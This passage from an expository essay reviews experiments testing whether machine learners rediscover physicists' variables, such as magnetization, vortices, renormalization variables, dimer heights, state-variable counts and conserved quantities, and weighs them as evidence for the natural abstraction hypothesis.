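A single latent variable can capture only the strongest pattern, so choosing to use just one determines much of the outcome. Huang (2017), in *Connecting phase transition theory with unsupervised learning*, measured how many latent variables gave the best reconstruction of unseen grids. For the checkerboard magnet, the best number was about 5 at T = 1.4 and about 90 at T = 2.9. It was 100 or more on a triangular grid, where three neighbouring spins cannot all differ and the cold state has no simple pattern. An autoencoder's objective rewards recording local detail that does not help predict distant spins, so it matches the hypothesis less well than an objective that rewards only long-range prediction.

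Other learners are trained on labelled grids. Wetzel and Scherzer (2017), in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, trained networks to tell ordered grids (below T = 1.6) from disordered ones (above 2.9). Each network processed small patches of the grid separately and averaged the results before classifying it. A network with one-spin patches classified grids by the size of the magnetization. A network with patches of two neighbouring spins could have used the magnetization too, but it used the average product of each pair, which is the energy with its sign reversed. Its validation error was about 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.19 for the one-spin network and 0.69 for random guessing. The one-spin network may have done worse because cold simulations sometimes get stuck in bands of up and down spins, which have low energy but little magnetization.

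This result is mixed evidence for convergence. Both networks learned variables that physicists already use, but they learned different ones from the same training data and labels.

### Why the method picks magnetization

Alamino (2024), in *Explaining the Machine Learning Solution of the Ising Model*, split the variance of the magnetization into a part from differences in its average between temperatures and a part from fluctuations at each temperature. He argued that the first part dominates, so principal component analysis picks out magnetization because it changes most over the sampled temperatures. He also called it essential to have the same number of samples at each temperature. On this account, the variable that the analysis finds depends partly on the experimenter's choice of data.

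The variance between temperatures is large only if the cold grids all point the same way. Wang's pointed up about as often as down, so their average magnetization was near zero at every temperature, and practically all the variance was within temperatures. Magnetization was still the first principal component because individual cold grids lie far from zero in both directions.

The number of grids doesn't strictly need to be equal across temperatures either. No two spins in this model are negatively correlated at any temperature, so on a symmetric grid, given enough samples, the equal-weight direction explains the most variance for any mixture of temperatures. The mixture determines by how much: magnetization accounts for nearly all the variance when every grid is cold, but barely more than the other waves when every grid is very hot.

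In other models, the choice of data can change which variable principal component analysis ranks first. Hu and colleagues studied a grid with three possible spins, +1, −1 and 0, in which neighbouring spins tend not to both be nonzero. As the grid cools, the nonzero sites tend towards a checkerboard arrangement. Principal component analysis of the raw spins gave no dominant component, because the signs of the nonzero spins are random and cancel out. When Hu and colleagues squared the spins first, the leading component was the number of nonzero sites, which falls from two thirds of the total to less than half on cooling, and the second was the checkerboard pattern. Sampling only a narrow range of low temperatures, where the count hardly changes, might well have reversed the order.

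### A transition without its order parameter

Wetzel and Scherzer also tried SU(2) lattice gauge theory, a simplified relative of the theory of the force that binds quarks. Its microstate consists of small matrices, one on each link of a four-dimensional grid, and four numbers a, b, c and d specify each matrix. The order parameter is the Polyakov loop, which one obtains by multiplying the matrices along a line in the time direction that closes on itself. Their grid had only two time steps, so the loop at one point in space was

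L = 2(a₀a₁ − b₀b₁ − c₀c₁ − d₀d₁).

They ran principal component analysis with two components. The size of the components and the reconstruction error both changed at couplings between 1.8 and 2.2, and a direct calculation put the transition at about 1.88. But neither component correlated with the Polyakov loop. The loop is a sum of products, and principal component analysis can form only weighted sums of its inputs. The changes may also come partly from the simulation, because every run started with the same link values and the samples at high couplings were still biased by them.

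A network trained on labelled phases did recover the loop. Wetzel and Scherzer shrank the network's input patch until performance collapsed, and found that one point in space at both time steps was enough. They then trained a network on such patches and fitted a 561-term polynomial to its output. The four products in L had coefficients of 7.4, −7.2, −7.3 and −7.5, while the next largest coefficients were around 0.3. This is about as explicit as recovery can be, although it required labels, a restricted network and a lot of human guidance.

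Finding a transition is therefore much weaker evidence than finding its order parameter. Some recent methods need only find the transition. *Detecting the 3D Ising model phase transition with a ground-state-trained autoencoder* (2026) describes an autoencoder trained only on perfectly ordered grids, and *Attention to Order* (2025) reports that transformers learn ordered Ising grids more easily than disordered ones. *Attention to Order* also notes that an autoencoder's latent variables are not guaranteed to match the order parameter. *Representation-Dependent Machine Learning of the Isotropic-Nematic Transition in the Lebwohl-Lasher Model* (2026), a study of a simulated liquid crystal, likewise does not assume that they match.

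### The vortices that networks miss

The two-dimensional XY model has been the hardest case. Its spins are arrows at angles θᵢ in a plane, with energy −J Σ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) over neighbours. On an infinite grid the magnetization is zero at every temperature above absolute zero, yet there is a transition at about T = 0.893. It involves vortices, points around which the arrows turn through a full circle, and antivortices, around which they turn the other way. Vortices and antivortices form tightly bound pairs below the transition and separate above it. To find them, one wraps each change of angle around a small square of four spins into the range from −180° to 180° and adds the changes. The total is 360° for a vortex, −360° for an antivortex and zero otherwise.

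Hu and colleagues found that principal component analysis of raw XY spins recovers the magnetization, which is not zero on a finite grid. Running the analysis on the vortices directly did not help, because vortices and antivortices cancel. It produced a dominant component only when Hu and colleagues removed the signs that distinguish vortices from antivortices, and the result looked like a gradual increase in the number of vortices, without a sharp transition.

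Training with labels did not solve the problem. In *Machine learning vortices at the Kosterlitz-Thouless transition*, Beach, Golubeva and Melko (2017) trained networks to classify grids of up to 64 × 64 arrows as above or below the transition temperature. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, did this well from raw angles, but apparently by using the magnetization rather than vortices. To check, they moved the boundary between the two labels to a false temperature and retrained the network. On the largest grid, it learned any false boundary below the true one with more than 98.5% accuracy. Magnetization falls steadily as the grid warms, so a network that uses it can easily learn a boundary at any of these temperatures. This would be hard to do using vortices, because they are rare and paired throughout the cold phase.

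They then built a network whose early layers could calculate vortices exactly, and trained it from three starting points:

| Early layers | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed to calculate vortices | Worst on grids smaller than 16 × 16, best on grids larger than 32 × 32 |
| Started at the vortex calculation, then free to change | Abandoned it on small grids, kept it from 32 × 32 upwards |
| Started at random | Never found vortices at any size |

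The networks' failure is partly excusable because the grids were small. At the transition, the magnetization shrinks only as L^(−1/8), where L is the side of the grid, so the side has to grow 256-fold to halve it. Magnetization is therefore a real and useful macrovariable on any grid that a laboratory is likely to simulate, and the textbook answer applies strictly only to an infinite grid. But this doesn't excuse the failure on the larger grids in the experiment, where the network with fixed vortex layers did best, perhaps partly because it had fewer parameters to adjust. The vortex calculation was also stable once in place. Ordinary training from a random start still didn't reach it, which shows that training can miss a variable even when the network can represent it and would benefit from using it.

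Later work has mostly avoided the difficulty. *Machine Learning of Frustrated Classical Spin Models. II. Kernel Principal Component Analysis* (2018) concluded that its unsupervised methods could hardly capture this kind of transition. In *Machine learning classification of two-dimensional vortex configurations* (2021), an unsupervised network located the transition, but its input was the positions of the vortices, so the experimenters had already identified them. Mochizuki and Miyajima (2025) reviewed the field in *Machine-Learning Detection of the Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless Transitions* and found that most successes used labels and only a few were unsupervised. Most also needed preprocessed data, or prior knowledge such as the number of phases. They describe two newer methods that need less preprocessing or prior knowledge, one of which trains a network to classify the phases of some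 spin models and then applies it to another. These methods locate transition temperatures but don't establish whether the networks represent vortices.

### Magnetization first, then energy

Most of these experiments examined a learner only after training. Weinmann and Klopotek (2026), in *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, followed 972 training runs on 16 × 16 Ising grids from start to finish. They used 300,000 grids at five temperatures near the critical point, and varied the autoencoder's depth and width, the number of latent variables (1, 8 or 64), the learning rate, the batch size and the random seeds.

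A typical run went through two stages. At first the autoencoder output a uniform grey, which came to match the average of each input grid, so it was reproducing only the magnetization. Later, boundaries between regions of up and down spins appeared, first large ones and then smaller ones, and the output's energy began to match the input's.

Magnetization came first because it reduces the error far more than any other single number could. With spins coded as 0 and 1, an autoencoder that produces the same grey for every input has a mean squared error of 0.25. One that matches each grid's own average has an error of about 0.1, which is about 60% lower. That 60% is again the average of m² over the data, the quantity that makes magnetization the first principal component. Linear PCA and the deep nonlinear autoencoder agree here largely because both minimise squared error on similar data.

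The shallower models later lost part of the magnetization. In the run Weinmann and Klopotek examined most closely, with eight latent variables, the error in the magnetization was smallest after about 1,000 training steps, then rose while finer detail improved. Until then, grids with similar magnetization had lain close together in the narrow layer, but this order weakened afterwards. Models with more latent variables lost less of the magnetization, so they attribute the loss to the limited space in the narrow layer. They found no sign that energy ever had its own latent direction. It seemed to be spread over averages at several scales. Even at the end, the outputs had too little energy because the finest detail was still missing.

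Some of the deepest autoencoders, with 16 nonlinear layers on each side of the narrow one, reached neither stage. At the fastest learning rate they produced the same average grid whatever the input, and at the middle rate only a fraction of the runs escaped this state. A single weighted sum of the spins would have done better. The networks had none of the usual aids for training at such depth, such as normalization or connections that skip layers, so this failure reflects the training procedure more than any difficulty in learning magnetization.

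The result of a test can also depend on how long the network trains. Hutchison and Yevick (2025), in *Grokking in the Ising Model*, trained a network to sort 8 × 8 grids into four energy ranges, starting from large weights chosen to delay generalization. The network soon memorized its 4,000 training examples but classified only about 55% of new grids correctly. More than 10,000 passes through the data later, its accuracy on new grids rose to about 83%. Without weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero, that accuracy stayed at 55%.

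## Magnets again: learning what matters far away

An autoencoder's training objective counts every spin equally, whether or not it affects anything far away. In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017) instead trained a network to compress a small patch of a magnet into a few binary digits that share as much information as possible with distant spins. This shared information is nearly the quantity Wentworth uses to define an abstraction.

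### The block, the buffer and the environment

Koch-Janusz and Ringel divided each sampled grid into regions. The network compresses a small patch called the block. The environment E is a region further out, and the calculation leaves out a buffer between the two, about as wide as the block. The network takes a weighted sum of the block's spins and sets a variable h to up or down with a probability that depends on the sum. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the mutual information I(h; E).

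The buffer removes short-range correlations. Neighbouring spins tend to match at any temperature, so a spin on the edge of the block helps predict the spin just outside it. Without a buffer, h could score well by recording the edge spins, even in a hot magnet, where the block's spins don't help predict distant ones.

Mutual information between many variables is hard to estimate, and the original method was slow. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021) made it several orders of magnitude faster by adding a matching task. A second network receives many values of h and many environments E, and learns to tell which pairs come from the same grid. Good matching is possible only if h and E share information, so the matching score gives a lower bound on I(h; E). Both networks train together to raise this score.

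### Why a majority beats a single spin

Suppose the distant environment points up or down with equal probability, and each spin in a 2 × 2 block independently matches it 70% of the time. The block can be summarised by one of its spins or by the majority of all four, with a coin toss to settle ties:

| What one keeps | Chance of guessing the distant direction | Information in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
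| One spin | 70% | 0.12 |
| The majority | 78% | 0.25 |
| All four spins | 78% | 0.38 |

The majority doubles the information because independent errors partly cancel. All four spins together contain even more because they also show the size of the majority, but a single binary h can't record that as well.

Real neighbours influence one another, so their errors are not independent. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues, 2018) added this influence to a similar model. The majority of four spins kept more information about the environment than a single spin did throughout the plotted range, though the gap vanished as the four spins became locked together. The majority of any three spins did exactly as well as the majority of all four. A two-two tie contains no information about the environment in this model, so breaking it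 with a coin flip works as well as leaving out one spin. The model therefore explains why voting helps, but it does not favour a four-spin vote over a three-spin vote.

In one dimension, keeping a single spin preserves more information about the surroundings than taking the majority. A block of two spins in a chain has separate environments on its left and right. If each spin perfectly copies its own side and the sides are unrelated, keeping one spin preserves one bit. The majority preserves only half a bit, because the two spins disagree half the time and a coin toss then breaks the tie. The best summary depends on the shape of the surroundings and on how much h can hold.

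On samples from a two-dimensional Ising grid, Koch-Janusz and Ringel's network gave all four spins of a 2 × 2 block equal weight, which is the majority rule physicists had used since the 1960s. For blocks of 4 × 4 and 6 × 6 spins, the weights concentrated on the edge, through which any influence on the outside has to pass, so the learned variable was no longer a plain average of the block.

### Repeating the compression

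Renormalization theory describes the effect of repeating such a compression. Replacing every 2 × 2 block with one spin gives a smaller grid that behaves roughly like a magnet at a different temperature. A magnet that starts below the critical temperature looks colder after each step, and one that starts above it looks hotter. A magnet at exactly the critical temperature looks the same at every scale. Most small changes to the microscopic rule, such as a weak extra interaction between diagonal neighbours, fade with each step, and physicists call them irrelevant. A few, such as an outside magnetic field, grow and are called relevant. Because the irrelevant changes fade, materials with different microscopic details can behave identically near their transitions.

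Koch-Janusz and Ringel retrained the network at each step as they shrank grids of 128 × 128 spins to 16 × 16. The diverging temperatures located the critical point to within 1%. They also estimated the exponent ν, which describes how the distance over which spins stay correlated grows near the critical temperature:

ξ ∝ |T − T_c|^(−ν).

The estimate was 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1. Because the uncertainty is large and the network had rediscovered the textbook rule, the estimate mainly confirms that the learned weights work when applied repeatedly.

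The theory also explains why this objective favours magnetization. At the critical point, the correlation between a quantity's values at two points a distance r apart falls as r^(−2Δ), where Δ is the quantity's scaling dimension. In the two-dimensional Ising model, Δ is 1/8 for magnetization and 1 for energy. When the distance grows tenfold, the magnetization correlation falls by 44% and the energy correlation by 99%. A learner that can keep only one number about a distant region should therefore keep the magnetization, even though Wetzel and Scherzer's network with two-spin patches used the energy to classify phases.

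Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, turned this intuition into a mathematical result. They considered compressions that minimise

I(V; h) − β I(h; E),

where V is the block and β sets how much distant information is worth relative to the cost of storing anything. When β is small, the best h ignores the block entirely. At a critical value of β, it starts to carry information, and for a wide buffer it depends on the block only through the quantity with the lowest scaling dimension. That value is given by

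1/β_c ≈ exp(−4πΔL_B/L),

where L_B is the length of the buffer and L the circumference of the cylinder on which the system sits. If the two lengths are equal, the right-hand side is about 0.2 for magnetization. The same expression with the energy's scaling dimension is about 60,000 times smaller. A numerical check on a critical Ising cylinder only three sites around agreed closely with the predicted compression, which followed the magnetization at the block's edge.

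The result means that any learner with room for one feature will find the same variable if it fully optimises this objective. This holds for systems with short-range interactions and a field-theory description, when the buffer is much longer than the circumference. The result does not guarantee that ordinary training reaches the optimum. The philosopher David Freeborn, in *Certifying Learned Variables* (2026), counts it among the reasons to trust a learned magnetic variable before anyone has recognised what it is.

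### One bit at any distance

Gökmen and colleagues measured the largest achievable I(h; E) with buffers up to eight sites wide. Below the critical temperature, this information was one bit at every width. Above the critical temperature, it fell exponentially as the buffer widened. At the critical temperature, it fell very slowly, roughly as the buffer's width to the power −0.09. The learned weights were uniform in cold magnets, concentrated on the edge near the critical point, and random in hot magnets, where there was no information to learn.

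This fits the Telephone Theorem, under which the amount of information has to settle at some limit as it travels. Here the limit is one bit in a cold magnet and zero in a hot one. But a single binary h can hold at most one bit, so the measurement shows that information about the overall direction survives and doesn't rule out that other information does too.

Wentworth has argued that, in a cold magnet, distant patches are approximately independent once one knows whether most spins point up or down, and that one can then predict the details of a patch from local interactions. This is not obvious, because the overall direction depends on every spin, so conditioning on it could in principle make all the spins dependent on one another.

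His argument compares two scales. Take a million spins at T = 2.0, where the magnetization is ±0.91. Their sum S is then near either +910,000 or −910,000, and within each of these peaks it varies by something like √N, or 1,000. Now multiply the probability of every grid by exp(S/30,000) and rescale the total to 1. Within a peak, the typical variation in S changes this factor by only about 3%. Between the peaks, it changes by a factor of about 10²⁶, so practically all the probability moves to the upward peak. The result is almost the distribution that one would get by conditioning on "up". The factor is also a product of one small term per spin, so the whole distribution still has a local form:

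P(s | up) ≈ (1/Z) ∏ exp(sᵢsⱼ/T) · ∏ exp(sᵢ/ν), with √N ≪ ν ≪ N.

The first product runs over neighbouring pairs, the second over single spins, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Here ν is a chosen scale, unrelated to the critical exponent. Physically, conditioning on the direction acts like a very weak magnetic field.

Wentworth presents this as a sketch, and he does not define how close the approximation has to be or bound its error. The argument needs two well-separated peaks, so it fails near the critical point, where the peaks of a finite grid broaden and merge. It also assumes that the temperature is known and uniform. Within those limits, and unlike the one-bit measurement, it gives a reason to think that the direction accounts for nearly all of the dependence between distant patches.

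Lenggenhager and colleagues proved a related result for chains, and it does not require low temperatures. If h keeps all the information a block contains about its environment, then the compressed variables far to the block's left and right are independent given h, which is the mediation condition for a natural latent. However, a single binary h usually cannot keep all of that information, as the two-spin block shows.

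### Dimers and a hidden height

Majority rule is an easy target because the compressed magnet looks like the original. The dimer model is harder. Each dimer covers one edge of a square grid, and every vertex must touch exactly one dimer. The input lists only which edges are occupied.

The useful large-scale variable is a height assigned to each square of the grid. The vertices are coloured alternately black and white, like a chessboard. Going clockwise around a black vertex, or anticlockwise around a white one, the height rises by 1 across each empty edge and falls by 3 across a dimer. Each vertex has three empty edges and one dimer, so a full circuit returns to the starting height. On large scales, one can treat the height as a smooth field whose slope obeys the same conservation law as an electric field in empty space.

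Koch-Janusz and Ringel had their network summarize an 8 × 8 patch of randomly placed dimers in two binary digits. The network had no access to the height construction, but its learned weights matched staggered arrangements of dimers, which correspond to slopes of the height field.

*Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test on dimers that prefer to lie parallel. Below a temperature of about 0.65, the dimers settle into one of four regular column patterns, and the two learned digits identified which one. Above that temperature, the shared information fell as a power of the buffer width. The transition between these phases is the same type as the XY model's, which most unsupervised methods had struggled to detect. One of the learned sums was an order parameter that physicists had already defined for the dimer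 model.

At low temperatures, another pair of learned sums, which respond to dimers around small squares, corresponded to the cosine and sine of a field φ, an angle proportional to the height. Gökmen and colleagues measured how the correlation of this pair decayed with distance in the limit of very high temperature, on a 128 × 128 grid. The fitted power was 2.00074, which implies a scaling dimension of 1.00037; the theoretical value is 1. This is the dimension of the cosine and sine of φ, although Freeborn describes it as the dimension of φ itself. The learner output only the signs of weighted sums, and the experimenters used known theory to identify those sums with the field.

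The dimer model also shows that even this objective does not always pick out individual variables. At very high temperatures, the best two sums were the horizontal and vertical slopes, but any rotated mixture of them preserved just as much information. As with Wang's four waves, the ambiguity comes from a symmetry of the system. Independent training runs found different mixtures of the same two slopes.

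### What the experimenters supplied

Koch-Janusz and Ringel described their method as working "without any prior knowledge about the system". It did not receive the energy formula, the height field or the order parameters. In the 2021 dimer experiments, however, the experimenters fixed an 8 × 8 block, buffers of two to eight sites, an environment four sites wide and an h of two binary digits, and they applied the same weights everywhere on the grid. The learner also relied on information about which sites are near and which are far, whereas Wang's principal component analysis received no information about neighbours.

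Their most important input was the objective. The information bottleneck, the general compression method behind this work, always needs a variable that defines what is relevant, as *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) stresses. Here that variable was the distant environment. The experiments are therefore good evidence that Wentworth's definition picks out variables that physicists find useful, but weaker evidence that learners with other objectives will converge on them.

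One of Koch-Janusz and Ringel's tests suggests the opposite. They added pairs of spins to the dimer grid that always fluctuated together but had no connection to the dimers or to other pairs. The network trained on distant information gave these spins almost no weight. When they trained a similar network on the same system only to model the data, with few hidden units, it learned the spin pairs but not the dimers. With more units it also learned dimer patterns, but not the staggered ones. The data-modelling network was small, so this does not show that a more capable one would also fail to learn the slopes.

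### Irregular and less familiar systems

The objective requires only samples, so researchers can apply it to systems with no energy formula or repeating grid. Gökmen and colleagues used it to locate a transition in a model that never reaches thermal equilibrium, in which clumps merge and shed pieces. The 2025 paper *Estimating classical mutual information between quantum subsystems with neural networks* uses a related neural estimator to measure how much information two parts of a quantum Ising magnet share, rather than to find a compressed variable.

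In *Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems* (2023), Gökmen, Biswas and colleagues extended the full method to irregular networks. On random graphs where neighbouring spins tend to differ, the method found the best division of the sites into two opposing groups. They also studied dimers on the Ammann-Beenker tiling, a pattern of squares and rhombuses that never repeats exactly but contains enlarged copies of itself. They took the blocks from the tiling's own structure, but chose the length of h by adding binary digits until the information stopped rising.

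For blocks centred on a vertex with eightfold symmetry, it stopped at four digits. The network used only eight of the 16 possible codes, each equally often. These eight codes formed a ring in which neighbours differed by one digit, and rotating the block by 45° moved each code to the next. So h indicated one of eight directions, one for each link to a neighbouring vertex in the enlarged tiling. Three digits are enough to label eight directions, but they preserved less information, probably because each digit is the sign of a weighted sum. Each sign divides the circle of directions with a straight line through its centre, and four such lines are needed to make eight sectors.

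The pointers on neighbouring vertices then paired up much as the original dimers had, at two successive scales. Physicists had conjectured that the dimers would reproduce their own behaviour on the enlarged tiling, but they had neither a proof nor a mechanism. Gökmen and colleagues had no complete answer key for this system, so they could check the learned variable only against the tiling's symmetry and the return of the dimer rule at larger scales.

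## Pendulums, oscillators and gases: conserved quantities and the number of state variables

Most of the magnet experiments used separate snapshots, so their learners didn't have to follow a system through time. With simulated motion, an experimenter can ask how many variables describe the system at one moment and which quantities stay constant. A frictionless pendulum has two state variables, its angle and its angular velocity, and one conserved quantity, its energy. Conserved quantities test the natural abstraction hypothesis more closely, because they are the simplest case of the deterministic constraints in the Telephone Theorem. Checking the number of state variables is easier, and it shows how a learner can describe a system correctly in variables that nobody recognises.

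### Counting state variables from video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, tried to count state variables from video alone. Each frame had 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 numbers. They first trained an autoencoder to predict the next frames from the preceding ones. Its narrow layer held 64 or 8,192 numbers, far more than are needed to describe a pendulum's state, so the encoded frames occupied only a curved, low-dimensional surface within the space of possible encodings.

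The intrinsic dimension of such a surface is the number of independent directions along it. Chen and colleagues estimated it with the Levina-Bickel method, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a curve, quadruples it on a sheet and multiplies it by eight in a solid. A second autoencoder then compressed the encoded frames to as many numbers as the system has dimensions.

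The appendix to *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, an earlier title of the same paper, compares the estimates with the known counts:

| System | Video | True count | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circular motion | Simulated | 2 | 2.19 |
| Spiral chemical wave | Simulated | 2 | 2.16 |
| Single pendulum | Simulated | 2 | 2.05 |
| Rigid double pendulum | Filmed | 4 | 4.71 |
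| Swing stick (a kinetic toy with two arms) | Filmed | 4 | 4.89 |
| Double pendulum with a spring for its upper arm | Simulated | 6 | 5.34 |

Rounding the estimates gives the right answer for the first three systems and 5 for each of the others. Chen and colleagues nevertheless used the true counts for the double pendulums, four variables for the rigid one and six for the elastic one. The estimates also depend on the choice of estimator, and two of the four alternatives they tried gave more than 5 for the circle.

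The circle's speed stayed constant within each video but differed between videos. Its two state variables are therefore position and speed, and speed is also a conserved quantity.

According to Columbia Engineering's account of the work (2022), two of the four variables the program found for the rigid double pendulum loosely matched the angles of its arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. When they restarted the program, it returned the same number of variables but different ones each time.

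We should expect this from the training objective. If an angle and a velocity are enough to predict the next frame, so is any other pair from which they can be calculated, such as their sum and difference. Some of the familiar information was present in scrambled form. For the elastic pendulum, a regression on the six learned variables recovered the two angles with errors of about 8° and 14°. Separate training runs therefore produced the same number of variables, but not the same variables. This is compatible with the theorem about natural latents, which guarantees only that one learner's latent is a function of the other's, but that guarantee is not enough for a person who wants to interpret the network.

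Later work added criteria for preferring some variables over others. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) estimates the dimension the same way but also requires the variables to change smoothly as the system moves. Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024) propose a general principle for choosing among representations and report variables that closely resemble the ones scientists chose. If that result holds up, a criterion that can be stated without knowing physics can identify the familiar variables, although prediction alone does not.

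### Counting what never changes

Liu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Poincaré*, found a way to count conserved quantities before identifying any of them. They treat each state of a system as a point in a space with N dimensions, one for each number in the state. As the system moves, the point traces a path. A pendulum's path is a closed loop in two dimensions, because it can reach only states with the energy it started with. Each further independent conserved quantity removes one more direction of movement, so

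number of conserved quantities = N − dimension of the surface that the path fills.

The formula assumes that the path eventually comes close to every state that the conserved quantities allow.

To measure the dimension, Liu and Tegmark move points off the path by random amounts of typical size L and train a neural network to pull them back towards it. The returned points spread out along the surface but hardly at all across it. Liu and Tegmark then apply principal component analysis to these points and count each direction with almost no spread as a conserved quantity.

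This gave the right number of conserved quantities for all five systems tested: one for a mass on a spring, three for a planet orbiting a star, one for a double pendulum, one for a particle in a magnetic trap and six for three bodies moving in a plane under gravity. Ordinary principal component analysis of the whole path did worst, because it can find only conserved quantities that are weighted sums of the state variables. A separate program that searches for formulas found 10 of the 13 that Liu and Tegmark were looking for, but not the energy of the three bodies or of the double pendulum at large angles.

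### An oscillator in two dimensions

A mass on springs that can move in a plane has a state of four numbers: its positions x and y and its momenta p_x and p_y. With a mass of 1, its motion is

x = A cos(ω_x t + φ), y = B cos(ω_y t + ψ).

The energies of the two directions never change:

H_x = ½(p_x² + ω_x² x²), H_y = ½(p_y² + ω_y² y²).

Fixing both leaves a surface of 4 − 2 = 2 dimensions, shaped like the surface of a doughnut. One angle on it gives the progress of the x oscillation, and the other gives that of the y oscillation.

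If the two frequencies are equal, the system returns to its starting state after one period. Its path is a one-dimensional closed curve, so there are 4 − 1 = 3 conserved quantities. The third is the angular momentum, x p_y − y p_x.

If the ratio of the frequencies is √2, the two oscillators never return to their starting points together. The path winds around the doughnut and comes arbitrarily close to every point on it. It therefore fills two dimensions, which leaves only 4 − 2 = 2 conserved quantities, the energies of the two oscillators.

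Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark (2022) studied this system in *AI Poincaré 2.0*, using a method that starts from the equations of motion instead of a recorded path. It trains several networks to output a conserved quantity and penalises them for duplicating one another. When one frequency was twice the other, the first author expected two conserved quantities, because angular momentum is no longer conserved. The method found three, and the researchers eventually realised that this was correct. The path still closes, so there is a third conserved quantity, although few physicists know it.

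When the ratio is irrational, a third quantity still has a formula, but it is discontinuous everywhere, so practically identical states can have completely different values of it. The same problem develops gradually as the ratio becomes a more complicated fraction. At a ratio of 17 to 23 the path does close, so strictly speaking the count is three. But if both amplitudes are 1 and each oscillation traces a circle in suitable units, neighbouring strands of the path are only about 0.22 apart, and a measurement error of that size makes it impossible to tell which strand the system is on. The networks' average departure from exact conservation was also about 13 times as large at this ratio as at equal frequencies. I think the practical count of two is more useful here, for the same reason that a ball's exact starting position is useless for predicting the crowded box an hour later.

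### Noise and short recordings

A short recording makes the count of conserved quantities too high. At a ratio of √2, the path looks like a simple curve at first, which suggests three. A surface starts to appear at a resolution of 0.2 only after about 18 oscillations in x, when the strands are on average that far apart. Liu and Tegmark saw a similar change when they slightly changed the exponent in the inverse-square law of gravity, from 2 to 2 + ε. The long axis of the orbit then turns by roughly ε per orbit, so its direction counts as conserved only in recordings shorter than about 1/ε orbits.

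Noise makes the count too low, because it pushes points off the surface in every direction. If L is smaller than the noise, all directions seem equally filled and no conserved quantity shows up. The curvature of the surface has the same effect when L is too large. Liu and Tegmark therefore look for an intermediate range where the count is stable, which for their systems was around L = 0.1 after rescaling the data. For the three bodies, they could still easily recover four of the six quantities, the position and velocity of the centre of mass, with noise of up to about 0.01.

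The number of conserved quantities also depends on the starting state. A double pendulum generally conserves only its total energy. For small swings, it behaves like two independent oscillators and conserves two quantities. When both arms start at about 65°, its motion repeats exactly and it conserves three. A ground-truth count must therefore be stated with the starting states, duration and precision it applies to.

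### Comparing whole trajectories

In *Discovering Conservation Laws using Optimal Transport and Manifold Learning*, Lu, Dangovski and Soljačić (2022) compare many trajectories, treating each as an unordered cloud of points. The distance between two clouds is the root-mean-square distance that the points of one would have to move to form the other, using the pairing that makes this distance smallest. An algorithm called a diffusion map then gives each cloud a few coordinates, placing similar clouds near each other. If only energy distinguishes the trajectories, they should line up in order of energy.

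For the mass on a spring, one can do the calculation by hand. In suitable units each cloud is a circle with a radius proportional to √E, and the distance between two clouds is the difference of their radii. The first coordinate turns out to be

cos(π √(E/E₀)),

where E₀ is the highest energy in the data. This always falls as E rises, so it puts the trajectories in the right order, but it is not the energy itself.

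Lu and colleagues therefore report rank correlations, which equal 1 whenever two quantities order the trajectories in the same way:

| System | Conserved quantity | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | Energy | 0.9997 |
| Pendulum with strong measurement noise | Energy | 0.998 |
| Planet | Size and direction of the orbit's long axis (two coordinates) | 0.994 and 0.992 |
| Planet | Angular momentum | 0.970 |
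| Double pendulum | Energy | 0.996 |
| Shallow-water waves | Three conserved integrals | 0.995, 0.994 and 0.985 |

These are strong results, and the method handles noise much better than a count from a single trajectory. But it also depends on the data. It cannot detect a quantity that has the same value in every trajectory, and a quantity that changes the shape of the cloud only slightly comes late in the list. For the planet, angular momentum was the sixth coordinate, after three redundant ones. Instead of the planet's energy E, the method found the orbit's size a, which equals −1/(2E).

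### Which count is the right one?

The correct number of conserved quantities in a system depends on how they are defined. Within a small region, a system with N state variables always has N − 1 quantities that are constant along its path, because one can label each path by where it came from. For three bodies in a plane N is 12, and Liu and colleagues counted 11 conserved quantities when they put no restriction on the networks. Physicists recognise only four: energy, angular momentum and two components of momentum. (The earlier count of six included the position of the centre of mass, which did not move in that simulation.) The program returned exactly four when they allowed only sums of terms for single bodies and for the distances between pairs.

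*From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (2026) addresses this problem by repeating the search over larger and larger regions of the state space and checking which quantities remain conserved. It uses neural deflation, a method that finds conserved quantities one after another. *Data-Driven Discovery of Conservation Laws from Trajectories via Neural Deflation* (Chen, Kevrekidis and colleagues, 2024) had extended that method from known equations to recorded trajectories and tested it on oscillators and several chains or groups of interacting particles.

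Neural deflation often looks for conserved quantities that are "in involution", meaning that the Poisson bracket of any two of them is zero. The review *Machine Learning of Nonlinear Waves* (2025) notes that there can be at most one such quantity per degree of freedom. The two-dimensional oscillator has two degrees of freedom, so the count is two even at equal frequencies, where AI Poincaré gives three. The count of two leaves out angular momentum, which is not in involution with the separate energies.

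A method also has to avoid reporting laws that don't exist. Ray (2026), in *From Data to Laws*, trained small networks to output a nearly constant number, converted the result into a formula and rejected any formula that varied too much along a trajectory or too little between trajectories. In tests on nine simulated systems, the method found a law in all four that Ray lists as having one and in none of the other five. It worked with 50 to 100 trajectories for most systems. But Ray chose the type of formula for each system. For the predator-prey model, for example, the search included the logarithms that appear in its conserved quantity. The five systems listed as having no law include a double pendulum, whose energy stays constant unless friction or an outside force acts on it.

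### Why a correct count does not single out energy

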